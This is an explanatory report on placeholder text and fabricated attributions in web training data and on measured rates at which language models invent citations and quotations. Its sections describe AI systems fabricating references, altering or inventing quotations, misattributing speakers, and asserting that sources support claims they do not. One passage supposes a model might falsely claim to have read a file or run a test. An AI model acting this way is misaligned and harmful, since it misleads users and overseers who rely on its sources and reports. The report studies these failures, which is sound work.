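# Placeholder text and fabricated attributions in web training data, and their effect on model honesty

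## What are placeholder text and fabricated attribution?

Placeholder text is dummy content that fills a space in a document until someone supplies the real content. The best-known example is "lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers put in a page layout before the copy is ready. A fabricated attribution credits a statement to a person or work that does not exist, or to a real one that is not its source. Both appear on the public web, which supplies much of the text that developers use to train large language models.

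Those models also invent sources. A user who asks for a reference may get a citation, with authors, journal and page numbers, for an article that doesn't exist. Models may do this partly because they were trained on so many invented sources. Few studies have tested this directly, and most of the relevant evidence concerns text that only resembles placeholders and fabricated attributions.

### How web pages become training data

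A training corpus usually begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive that goes back to 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reported that the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes, but the project's main crawl engineer called its share of the web "very, very small".

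Text extraction then strips out menus and page code. Heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules, drop pages or lines that look like junk, such as those containing "lorem ipsum". Deduplication removes repeated documents and passages, often including near-duplicates that differ by only a few words. Finally, a small model called a quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the developers keep those that score well. The details vary, but *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a mid-sized language model, describes roughly this sequence for Common Crawl pages up to October 2025. Its pipeline ends with further models that score each document on qualities such as factual accuracy and "web noise".

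In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across the whole corpus. This produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's or models' preferences between answers, and rewards. Pretraining uses by far the most data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, compared with 150 to 200 billion in the later stages of base training. They also published the data, so outsiders can look up what the models were trained on.

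### Five kinds of text

Template pages repeat the same text and change only details such as names, places or dates. A plumbing company might publish four hundred pages, one per town, each promising the fastest emergency plumber in that town. Everything on such a page could be true, but training on all four hundred repeatedly exposes a model to the same wording with a slot that almost anything can fill.

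Unfilled placeholders are pieces of stand-in text that nobody replaced, such as a block of lorem ipsum on a live site or a letter signed "[Your Name]".

A stub quote is a statement in quotation marks with no identifiable speaker. Typical examples are the testimonials in website templates, which attribute praise for an unspecified service to "Client Name" or "Happy Customer". If the site's owner leaves the testimonial unchanged, it is published with the rest of the site.

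Language models now also produce invented sources in bulk. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave models 30 prompts that asked for a fictional expert. One version of Claude, Anthropic's model, used the name "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers. They then searched the web for the name and found a volcano expert, a clinic staff member and a philosophy lecturer, none of whom they could trace to a real person in that job, though they note that real people have the name. On Zenodo, a repository where anyone can deposit papers, they found 1,655 records attributed to two nonexistent journals, and Vasquez was the most frequent author. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes a false rumor on Facebook that Alex Pretti, a nurse whom US Border Patrol agents had killed, had earlier lost his job for misconduct. The rumor cited an "executive director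 Dr. Elena Vasquez".

The remaining kind credits real people with invented quotations. In September 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, reported that the technology site WinBuzzer had attributed a quotation to EFF staff member Corynne McSherry that she never said. The link beside it did not lead to a working page. The journalist who wrote the story reused the quotation in two later ones. When the EFF complained, he apologized and said the error came from the AI tools he used for research and citations.

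Placeholder text and fabricated attribution overlap. A sample reference in a set of instructions is a harmless placeholder, but once somebody cites it, it becomes a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a work that does not exist. This has happened surprisingly often.

### The phantom reference

The author guidelines of an Elsevier journal cited an article that Elsevier had made up to show authors how to format a reference. The article was called "The art of writing a scientific article" and was attributed to Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*, published in 2000. Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, noticed the reference and wondered if the first author was his former colleague John van de Geer, though the spelling was different. When he looked further, he found that a journal with nearly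 the same name had started only in 2002, and that Hanraads seemed to have written nothing else. The volume number was also odd, because journals in the field normally publish one volume a year.

Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, report that it had nevertheless been cited 398 times in the Web of Science, a large citation index, as of October 24, 2017. Nearly 90% of the citing papers were conference papers, and nearly two-thirds of those appeared in Procedia, a group of Elsevier proceedings series whose papers conference organizers select and review. About forty of the citing papers, however, were in well-established journals.

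To find out why these papers cited the phantom reference, Harzing looked for the twenty most-cited of them and obtained twelve. The reference was first in the list in six papers and last in three, which suggested that it was a leftover. She then found a conference website that still had its submission template online. The template laid out an entire paper, from title to references, and the references included Van der Geer. Authors had typed their own text over the template, and some had forgotten to delete the sample reference, or perhaps had not understood that they should. Two of the papers had also kept Elsevier's sample book and book chapter.

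This accounts for the reference lists, but not for why eight of the twelve papers also cited the phantom in their text, to support statements unrelated to scientific writing. Harzing suspects that numbered references make such errors hard for authors and editors to spot, and that a bug in the typesetting software may have contributed, but she admits she is puzzled. Reporters for Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* contacted several of the citing researchers, who all called it some kind of mistake. One thought the phantom had replaced a genuine reference that looked similar.

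Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the error, but it persisted. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found more than 500 citations of the phantom reference, even though Elsevier had by then closed the two proceedings series that produced most of them. Of the nineteen journal articles that had cited it since the start of 2018, she could read eleven, and eight of those used it to support an unrelated claim. Google Scholar, which covers more of the literature, showed 1,180 citations on November 11, 2020, according to Books We Read (2020), a Rutgers University blog.

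The guidelines and the citing papers differ as training text. The guidelines surround the reference with formatting instructions, which mark it as a sample. In a chemistry paper, the same reference is cited for a factual claim and formatted like the genuine references around it, so nothing on the page shows that it is fake. Harzing's counts are of placeholder text itself and show that it can spread, but they measure the carelessness of human authors, not what a model does after training on the resulting text.

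It is harder to tell who made the mistake in newer phantom references. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes a manuscript submitted to the journal he helps edit that cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article of his that he had never written. He searched the web and found the same title attributed to a different journal and year, with a co-author. A chatbot is the most obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined an invented article credited to the same two authors, which had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay does not fully trust those dates because the outlets were poor, but he suspects that typos and careless copying account for some of the problem, helped by Google Scholar,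 which creates records for some references it cannot match to any document.

### Invented speakers in news stories

In June 2026 the EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had, within two months, quoted five EFF experts who do not exist: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. The EFF tried to reach the site and got no answer. On June 9 the site published another story that quoted a fictitious EFF executive director.

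The EFF does not claim to know whether a language model wrote these articles, but one of the names, "Sarah Chen", suggests that one might have. It is among the default names that Brzozowski and Chung tracked, and it appeared in up to 13% of one Claude model's answers when they asked for a single expert. The name is also common enough that a human hoaxer could have picked it.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had a similar experience after its staff set up an AI agent in October 2025 to alert them whenever a news story mentioned their research. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) reports that within days the alerts turned up unfamiliar sites with made-up quotes from the center's director, Emily Bell, about the launch of Elon Musk's online encyclopedia Grokipedia. The sites called her "Dr. Emily Bell", though she has no doctorate.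 One article carried the byline of a real journalist who had no connection with the site, and another site cited statistics from Tow Center reports that the center never published.

The *Columbia Journalism Review* doubts that any of these sites has many readers. A small readership limits the harm to Bell's reputation, but a crawler can save a page that hardly anyone has read. Brzozowski told Maiberg that text containing the names models often generate is already entering the training data of models trained on scraped web pages.

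A model could memorize the phantom reference during training because it is a single string that recurs hundreds of times with little variation. The EFF's imaginary experts in these articles have different names and say different things, so a model could learn only the pattern they share, which is a plausible name, a real institution and a sentence of comment.

### Honesty and accuracy

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported. Accuracy depends only on whether a statement is true. Honesty about sources means asserting only what one has grounds for, including claims about where a statement comes from. A model can be dishonest in this sense without intending to deceive, so the definition can be applied without settling whether models have intentions.

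Accuracy and honesty don't always go together. If a model correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain but cites an article it has just made up, the answer is still dishonest, because attributing a claim to a source is also an assertion. Another model might recommend the Van der Geer article to a student after seeing it in a thousand reference lists. That model is wrong, but it has about as much reason to believe the article exists as it does for many real papers.

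An invented reference in a model's answer may repeat something the model learned, or it may be a new combination of familiar parts. A study of the Williamson phantom concludes that such citations combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways, according to the summary that accompanies Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* The model may also state a source despite signs that it lacks knowledge of it, such as naming different authors each time someone asks, and this is the plainest failure of honesty. Corrupted citations, in which a real work appears with a wrong year or a missing author, are a milder problem and need to be counted separately because the work can still be found.

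How often a reference appears in the training data probably affects which of these happens. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models memorize highly cited papers, and so get them right more often, but have to generate the details of obscure ones. If that is correct, the phantom reference may be easier for a model to recall exactly than most genuine ones.

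### Copying, habit and spread

Whether bad source text makes models less honest is really three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Models can reproduce errors similar to placeholder text and fabricated attributions. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) followed the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy", which arose when scanning software merged two columns of a 1950s paper. When they gave models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persists in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl. However, the test involved a term rather than a source, and the snippets were a strong cue, so it shows more about what models can be prompted to reproduce than what they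 would produce unprompted. Brzozowski and Chung describe earlier work on models further trained on text written by Claude. From those models' outputs, the researchers recovered "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", an expert whom Claude had invented and included in training texts on five unrelated subjects. In this case, an invented source passed from training text into a model, though from a small, concentrated dataset rather than a web crawl. Tay doubts that old phantom references do the same in pretraining, because they make up such a tiny fraction of the data. He knows of no direct test and suggests checking whether models produce known historical phantoms unusually often.

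A model might learn from fabricated attributions to put anything plausible where a source belongs. Evidence for this would be that models trained on more fabricated attributions invent more names and titles that appear nowhere in their training data. The default names are not evidence of this, because Brzozowski and Chung asked for fictional experts. Their results show which name a model uses when the user wants an invented one.

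A model that has learned to supply sources it does not have might also claim that it read a file it never opened or ran a test it skipped. Or the habit might stay limited to bylines and reference lists, just as a novelist can invent experts in fiction and be honest elsewhere.

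## How much of this text do web corpora contain?

A brief search found no count of invented quotations or speakers in any training corpus. Researchers have measured how much of the web is machine-written, how often machine-written news stories contain false claims, and how many references in scientific papers cite works that do not exist. Only the studies of references count fabricated attributions directly.

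### Machine-written pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of machine-written pages, analyzes 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of the pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited.

A few websites receive most of the web's links, and a simple random sample would contain very few pages from them. So the researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They sampled each tier separately and weighted the results to match the whole snapshot. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which were about 42% of what Common Crawl had saved.

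Detectors of machine-written text both flag human writing and miss machine writing, and they make many mistakes on ordinary web pages. The study's main detector, an open version of a product called Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Language models had written almost none of the web by then, so nearly all of these flags must have been false. A stronger commercial detector, run on 20,100 pages from the same years as a check, flagged only two. On text of known origin, the main detector caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English samples but only 36% of those in other languages.

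With both error rates in hand, one can work back from the share of flagged pages to the true share. Suppose the detector flags 25% of English-only pages. If it catches 72.5% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, the true share *p* satisfies

0.25 = 0.725*p* + 0.045(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* ≈ 0.30. The full model estimates the error rates and the true share together, uses a second detector on pages containing English, and lets the false-positive rate vary with language, text length, type of domain and PageRank tier.

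The second detector, Binoculars, contributes little, because in the fitted model it flagged machine-written pages about as often as human-written ones. The published 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrow for an estimate that depends so heavily on one detector. The figures for other languages are even less reliable, since more than half of the non-English pages were in languages absent from the test collections.

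The upward trend is more reliable than the exact level. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Growth was fastest on obscure sites. In August 2026 the share was 27.5% in the least linked-to tier, which includes small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. It was 11.6% in the most linked-to tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's website. The two lowest tiers held about 70% of the pages and accounted for nearly 80% of the increase since December 2021. The share was around 6% on government and university domains and 29.5% on .com domains.

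The 24% figure counts AI-generated text, whether or not it is fabricated. It would include a bakery's opening hours tidied up by a chatbot, but not a professor invented by a human hoaxer. It also mostly excludes placeholder text, because people were publishing lorem ipsum and sample testimonials long before language models existed. False positives clustered within particular sites, and Visokay and colleagues think the detector may have been reacting to those sites' templates.

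The share of machine-written text in any model's training data differs from 24%. Developers filter and deduplicate a crawl before they use it, and they often combine snapshots from many years, most of which contain much less machine-written text than the latest one.

### Sites written mostly by machine

A page can count as AI-generated after light editing. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) is a method for finding sites where a language model wrote nearly everything. It scores 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and passes the spread of scores to a simple classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on sites from 2014 and on copies of such sites whose main text they had replaced with a model's output. In tests, it mislabeled 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed 1.5% of the machine-written ones.

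Of 117,069 sites in Common Crawl with pages from 2020 to July 2026, the method labeled 7.3% as mostly machine-written. The share rose from 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% among those that first appeared in the first half of 2025. It then fell to 20.9% for early 2026, probably because the method misses the output of newer models. The method detected none of the 67 sites that the researchers generated with the website builder Wix in September 2026, so they treat all their figures as lower bounds.

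The method also discards pages that share more than half of their text with other pages on the same site. This makes the classification more accurate but removes much of the template text, such as the plumbing company's four hundred town pages, so the results are of little use for estimating how common such pages are.

He, Ardi and colleagues found fabricated attribution on a large scale in eighteen of the machine-written sites, which all sent their advertising income to the same account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single fictitious author with a generic biography and an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites had published more than 290,000 posts, which shows that a single owner can publish hundreds of thousands of false bylines. It isn't known how many of these posts have reached a training corpus.

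### False claims in newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked a small sample of machine-written text to see how often it was false. They first used Pangram to classify 186,507 online articles published by 1,528 newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. At papers with a circulation above 100,000, the two labels together covered only 1.7% of articles.

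They then checked 100 articles from the AI-generated group and 100 from the human-written group by hand, and found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. Typical errors included fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates, but the researchers did not report a separate number for fabricated quotes. In one case they compared an article about a meeting of local commissioners with the transcript and could not find most of the article's quotations. The speakers had generally said something similar in other words, which is less serious than inventing an expert.

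If these rates hold across the whole sample, AI-generated articles with a false claim would make up about 2% of all articles (5.2% × 41%), and human-written ones about 4.5% (90.9% × 5%). The second figure is rough because it depends on five articles, and the check left out the mixed group. Human errors may also differ in kind, with more wrong dates and fewer invented quotes. Even so, the amount of machine-written text in a corpus is a poor guide to the amount of false text in it.

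Russell and colleagues also ran long quotations through the detector separately. Among articles with some AI use and at least one quotation of more than 50 words, 76.1% had at least one quotation that looked human-written. They take this as a sign that many of these articles rely on authentic quotes. That may be right, but the detector only estimates whether a person or an AI wrote the words, not whether anyone said them. An invented quotation can look human-written, and a genuine one can look machine-written if the speaker used a chatbot to prepare a statement, as probably happened in a *Calexico Chronicle* story. Most quotations in news stories are also too short for the test.

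### Invented references in scientific papers

References are easier to check, because databases list most scientific works. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They looked up each title in an index built from the databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1%. They then used a language model to help set aside references to non-academic sources and correct titles that their software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

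Some genuine works still failed to match, because of formatting problems or because no database listed them. The researchers therefore estimated an overall rate of invented references instead of judging each one. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they used it as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. For example, if 0.5% of references had failed to match before 2023 and 0.9% failed in 2025, the estimated rate of invented references would be 0.4%.

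| Collection | Contents | Estimated rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal papers, mostly biomedical | 0.27% | 8,140 |

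At the arXiv rate, a paper with 30 references would contain an average of 30 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.12 invented ones, or about one for every nine papers. At the SSRN rate, it would contain 30 × 0.0191 ≈ 0.57, or more than one for every two papers. Some papers contain several invented references, so the share of papers with at least one is lower than these averages.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued through the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total despite its low rate, because it is much larger than the others.

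The method assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old rate. If authors had started to cite more works that databases don't list, the excess would include those. But language models are the more likely cause, because the rate was higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

The researchers consider their total a lower bound. They counted only titles that do not exist, so they would normally miss a corrupted citation with a real title, or a real work cited for a claim it does not contain. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. The Van der Geer reference has 1,180 citations there, so they would probably have accepted it. The method is therefore weakest on old, nonexistent references that many authors have copied, which are also the ones a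 model is most likely to memorize.

Most of the invented references were scattered among genuine ones. Papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers in which at least half the references were unmatched became only slightly more common. The credited authors were often real people. Those in invented arXiv references whom the researchers could link to a real person had on average 68.8% more publications than authors credited in comparable genuine references. Williamson, who was credited with an article on data in education that he never wrote, is typical in this respect.

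Existing checks remove few of these references. arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and the rejected papers had a higher rate of invented references, reaching 2.2% by August 2025. But the moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions got through. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through peer review, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

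Google Scholar then creates entries for some of the invented works. The researchers found that the rate of such entries had risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. An author who searches for an invented title may find an entry for it and conclude that the work exists.

If a phantom reference takes up about 50 tokens, 146,932 of them come to about 7 million tokens, or roughly one in every million of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. This supports Tay's doubt that phantom references influence a model much, although copies on other websites and the rest of the scientific literature would raise the number. For a model learning what belongs in a reference list, the share of references matters more than the share of tokens. That share is larger, but even on SSRN the estimated excess is only about 2% of references.

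### Older corpora and smaller languages

Machine-generated text was in training data well before ChatGPT. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Unexpectedly, Google Patents, which uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English, supplied more of the text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Some applicants file their own English translations, so the machine-translated share may be smaller.

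Many of the older patents were also scanned from paper by software that misspelled some words and dropped others. The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" began with a similar scanning error. Some patents were scanned and then translated.

The audit lists about 90,700 patents, and C4 has 365 million documents, so the translated patents make up far less than 0.01% of the corpus by number. Dodge and colleagues looked for machine-generated text only on this site and gave no figure for C4 as a whole, but they predicted that its share of web corpora would grow. The translated patents are not fabricated in the sense relevant to this report, since even a badly translated patent has a real inventor.

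Automatically produced text can make up much more of what is available in smaller languages. Earlier work cited by He, Ardi and colleagues shows that much of the web in such languages is machine-translated. In an extreme case, a program called Lsjbot wrote most of the articles in the Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, by inserting details from databases into fixed sentence patterns. These articles are template text in the strict sense, although most of them describe real places and species.

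Current detectors can't show how much language models have added to this. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English contained AI text, compared with 32.8% of English-only pages, but they group all non-English languages together. In American newspapers, AI use was more common in articles in other languages (31.0%) than in English ones (8.0%). Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish, so we can learn little about smaller languages from these figures either.

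### Counting quotations and placeholders

Some placeholders would be easy to count. Anyone with enough computing power could search Olmo 3's published training data for "[Your Name]" or for testimonials from a "Happy Customer". The result would apply only to that corpus, because other developers filter their data differently. C4, for instance, leaves out pages that contain lorem ipsum. A search would also turn up guides to filling in a letter, and someone would have to separate these from letters that the writer forgot to fill in.

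Invented quotations are much harder to count, because no database lists everything people have said. A search for "Elena Vasquez" would find real people as well as the invented volcano expert. The EFF could identify five nonexistent experts described as its staff because it knows who works there, and Emily Bell could recognize quotes she had never given. A researcher with a sample of quotations from a web corpus would have to trace each speaker and then look for a recording, a transcript or an earlier publication. Many genuine quotations would have no such record, so the researcher could not count every untraceable quotation as invented. Zhao and colleagues dealt with the same problem by comparing references before and after 2022, and a similar comparison might work for named experts in news stories.

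## How often do models invent citations and quotations?

Language models that cannot search the web still invent many of the references people request. In a 2026 test of 26 models, 55% of the answers cited a work the researchers could not find, compared with 35% for the newest models. Models that work from documents invent far fewer references, but they still get details wrong and cite real sources for claims the sources do not make. Researchers know much less about invented quotations.

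### Four errors and how to check for them

Researchers look for fabricated citations by searching for the titles in databases such as PubMed, Crossref and OpenAlex, and must decide how closely a title has to match. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered a possible match only if a text-comparison program scored the similarity of the two titles at 0.90 or higher out of 1, then checked by hand that it was the same paper. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of citation-checking tools, the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

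To find corrupted citations, researchers compare each field (author, title, year and so on) with an authoritative record of the real work. The results depend heavily on how strict the comparison is. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the author field was correct in 90.7% of references when only the first author's surname had to match, but in 79.6% when all the surnames did.

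A quotation can be invented, altered or credited to the wrong person. If the source is available, a program can search it for the exact words, allowing for ellipses and small differences in punctuation, but someone still has to check who said them.

Finally, a source can be real and correctly described but not support the claim. To detect this, somebody has to read the source, and researchers often give that job to another model. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) shows why this is risky. It tested models on legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page. When the models approved a bad citation, roughly two-thirds of the time they used phrases such as "expressly states" or "directly supports" to assert that the page backed the claim. Some of the harder passages that GPT-5 wrongly approved contained a word-for-word quotation. In 92% of these, the quoted words were not on the cited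 page, so GPT-5 could have rejected them just by looking for the words.

### References from memory

The most cited figures are still from 2023, when Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They checked the 636 references by hand and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the same period and, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), found that error rates fell from over 70% to under 50% with more advanced models. When Linardon and colleagues later tested GPT-4o on mental health, about 6% of its references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

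Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten commercial models in four academic fields. Naser classified between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of each model's references as hallucinated. The rate was lowest in artificial intelligence and language processing (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%).

These percentages are not rates of fabricated citations, however. Naser's program compared each reference with database records and gave it a score of

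100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement),

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Anything below 80 counted as hallucinated. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year would score 60 and fail, although the paper exists. If a model dropped a subtitle and kept six of a title's twelve words, the reference would score 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 and also fail, even with the right authors and year.

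Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them to be real. Accepting all references in this range reduces the overall share without a match from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Haiku 4.5's share from 56.8% to 22.8%. Of the references counted as hallucinated, 6.0% resembled no indexed work, which is about 2.5% of all references. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them. That may be an overstatement, because an invented title made of words common in its field would also partly match an indexed work.

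Naser gave each model the same request three times. References that a model produced only once matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it produced at least twice.

None of the ten models gave a formal reference unless the question asked for one, so these rates describe what models do when asked for references. The wording of the request may also matter. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against three databases. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those from unconstrained prompts more often made unsupported claims. The sample is small, averaging nine documents per system, and the result combines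 fabricated and corrupted citations.

### Newer models

Topaz and colleagues give the best recent figures. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it in full, without web search. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no known paper. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and 12.0% named a real paper without one. In the remaining 1.7%, the models declined.

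The 55.4% average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references, and in every family with models of different sizes, the smallest found the fewest real papers. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of the answers were fabricated. A real title that a model had heavily reworded could also count as fabricated, though the manual review and four databases should have limited such mistakes.

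Some models were good at naming a real paper but bad at describing it.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Author list correct, among those | Correct in every field, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

No model did better than Opus 4.6 in the last column. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, mainly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, explaining that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. This report defines declining as the honest answer when a model does not know. But 21.3% of the references Opus 4.8 did supply were fabricated, so it often answered when it should have declined. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the requests, and every other model declined less than 3%.

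Allowing models to say they don't know does not eliminate fabricated citations either. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked about articles of Saudi data protection law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and allowed models to reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right in 60% of 153 answers and had a fabrication rate of 24%. The benchmark records article numbers that don't exist in the law separately from real but incorrect articles, much as other studies separate nonexistent papers from misdescribed ones.

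Fifty of Topaz and colleagues' 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, so the study comes close to a test that Tay proposed, of whether models reproduce known phantom references. The models rarely did. The titles they supplied had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published phantom, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap in identifiers was 0.1%. This is evidence against the idea that models mainly copy invented references from their training data, but it is not conclusive, because most of these phantoms probably appeared in a single paper, and some may have appeared after developers had collected the training data. The result might differ for the Van der Geer reference, which hundreds of papers repeat. The test also can't show whether training on many invented references leads a model to invent its own.

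There seem to be no comparable figures yet for models released in late 2026. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document on the model's testing and safety, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but hallucination covers much more than invented references. On AA-Omniscience, a general-knowledge benchmark, Claude Fable 5 ranked first at recalling facts but only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. If the same is true of references, a model could know more real papers than other models do and still invent one when it doesn't know the answer.

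### Which details fail

Models get author names wrong more often than any other part of a reference. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, which produced 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics from memory. The researchers looked up each reference in OpenAlex and had another model search the web for the doubtful ones. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

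When models had to give 15 references at once, none got the authors right more than 14% of the time. They were more accurate on journals and conferences, and somewhat better still on titles and years. Accuracy was almost the same across eight citation styles, including APA and Chicago, but it varied with the number of references requested. One Qwen3 model gave a correct title in 55.2% of references when it had to supply five, and in 34.4% when it had to supply 15. The first two references in a list were usually the most accurate.

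These low figures include invented papers, for which hardly any detail can be right. Topaz and colleagues found the same weakness among real papers. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. The model typically got the first author right and made up the others, possibly because running text usually names only the first author, followed by "et al.", so models see the full list much less often.

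A real paper cited with three invented co-authors counts as both a corrupted citation and a fabricated attribution, because the model has credited the paper to people who did not write it.

### Quotations

The largest audit of quotations in models' answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covers answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They compared each direct quotation with the cited source and checked whether the answer named the right speaker.

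The BBC and EBU found that 12% of the 1,053 answers containing a direct quotation had significant errors in the quoted words or the speaker. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also used the fewest quotations. In an answer about Viktor Orbán, Gemini quoted a description of him as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" that did not appear in the source. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by one of his ministers, although the source named the correct speaker.

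Perplexity invented and altered quotations in one answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham. The journalists could not find two of the quotations anywhere. It also changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a quotation from the head of the Unite union. The meaning barely changed, but the words in quotation marks were no longer hers. Someone checking only whether the answer was accurate might well have missed this change.

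An earlier BBC study found a similar rate, 13%, but Press Gazette reports that this came from eight faulty quotations in 62 answers, too few to show whether the assistants have improved. The larger audit is also dated, since it tested free products from May and June 2025.

Newer models copy text much more reliably when they are given the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions, and told the models to support every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the quotations, and another model judged whether they supported the claims.

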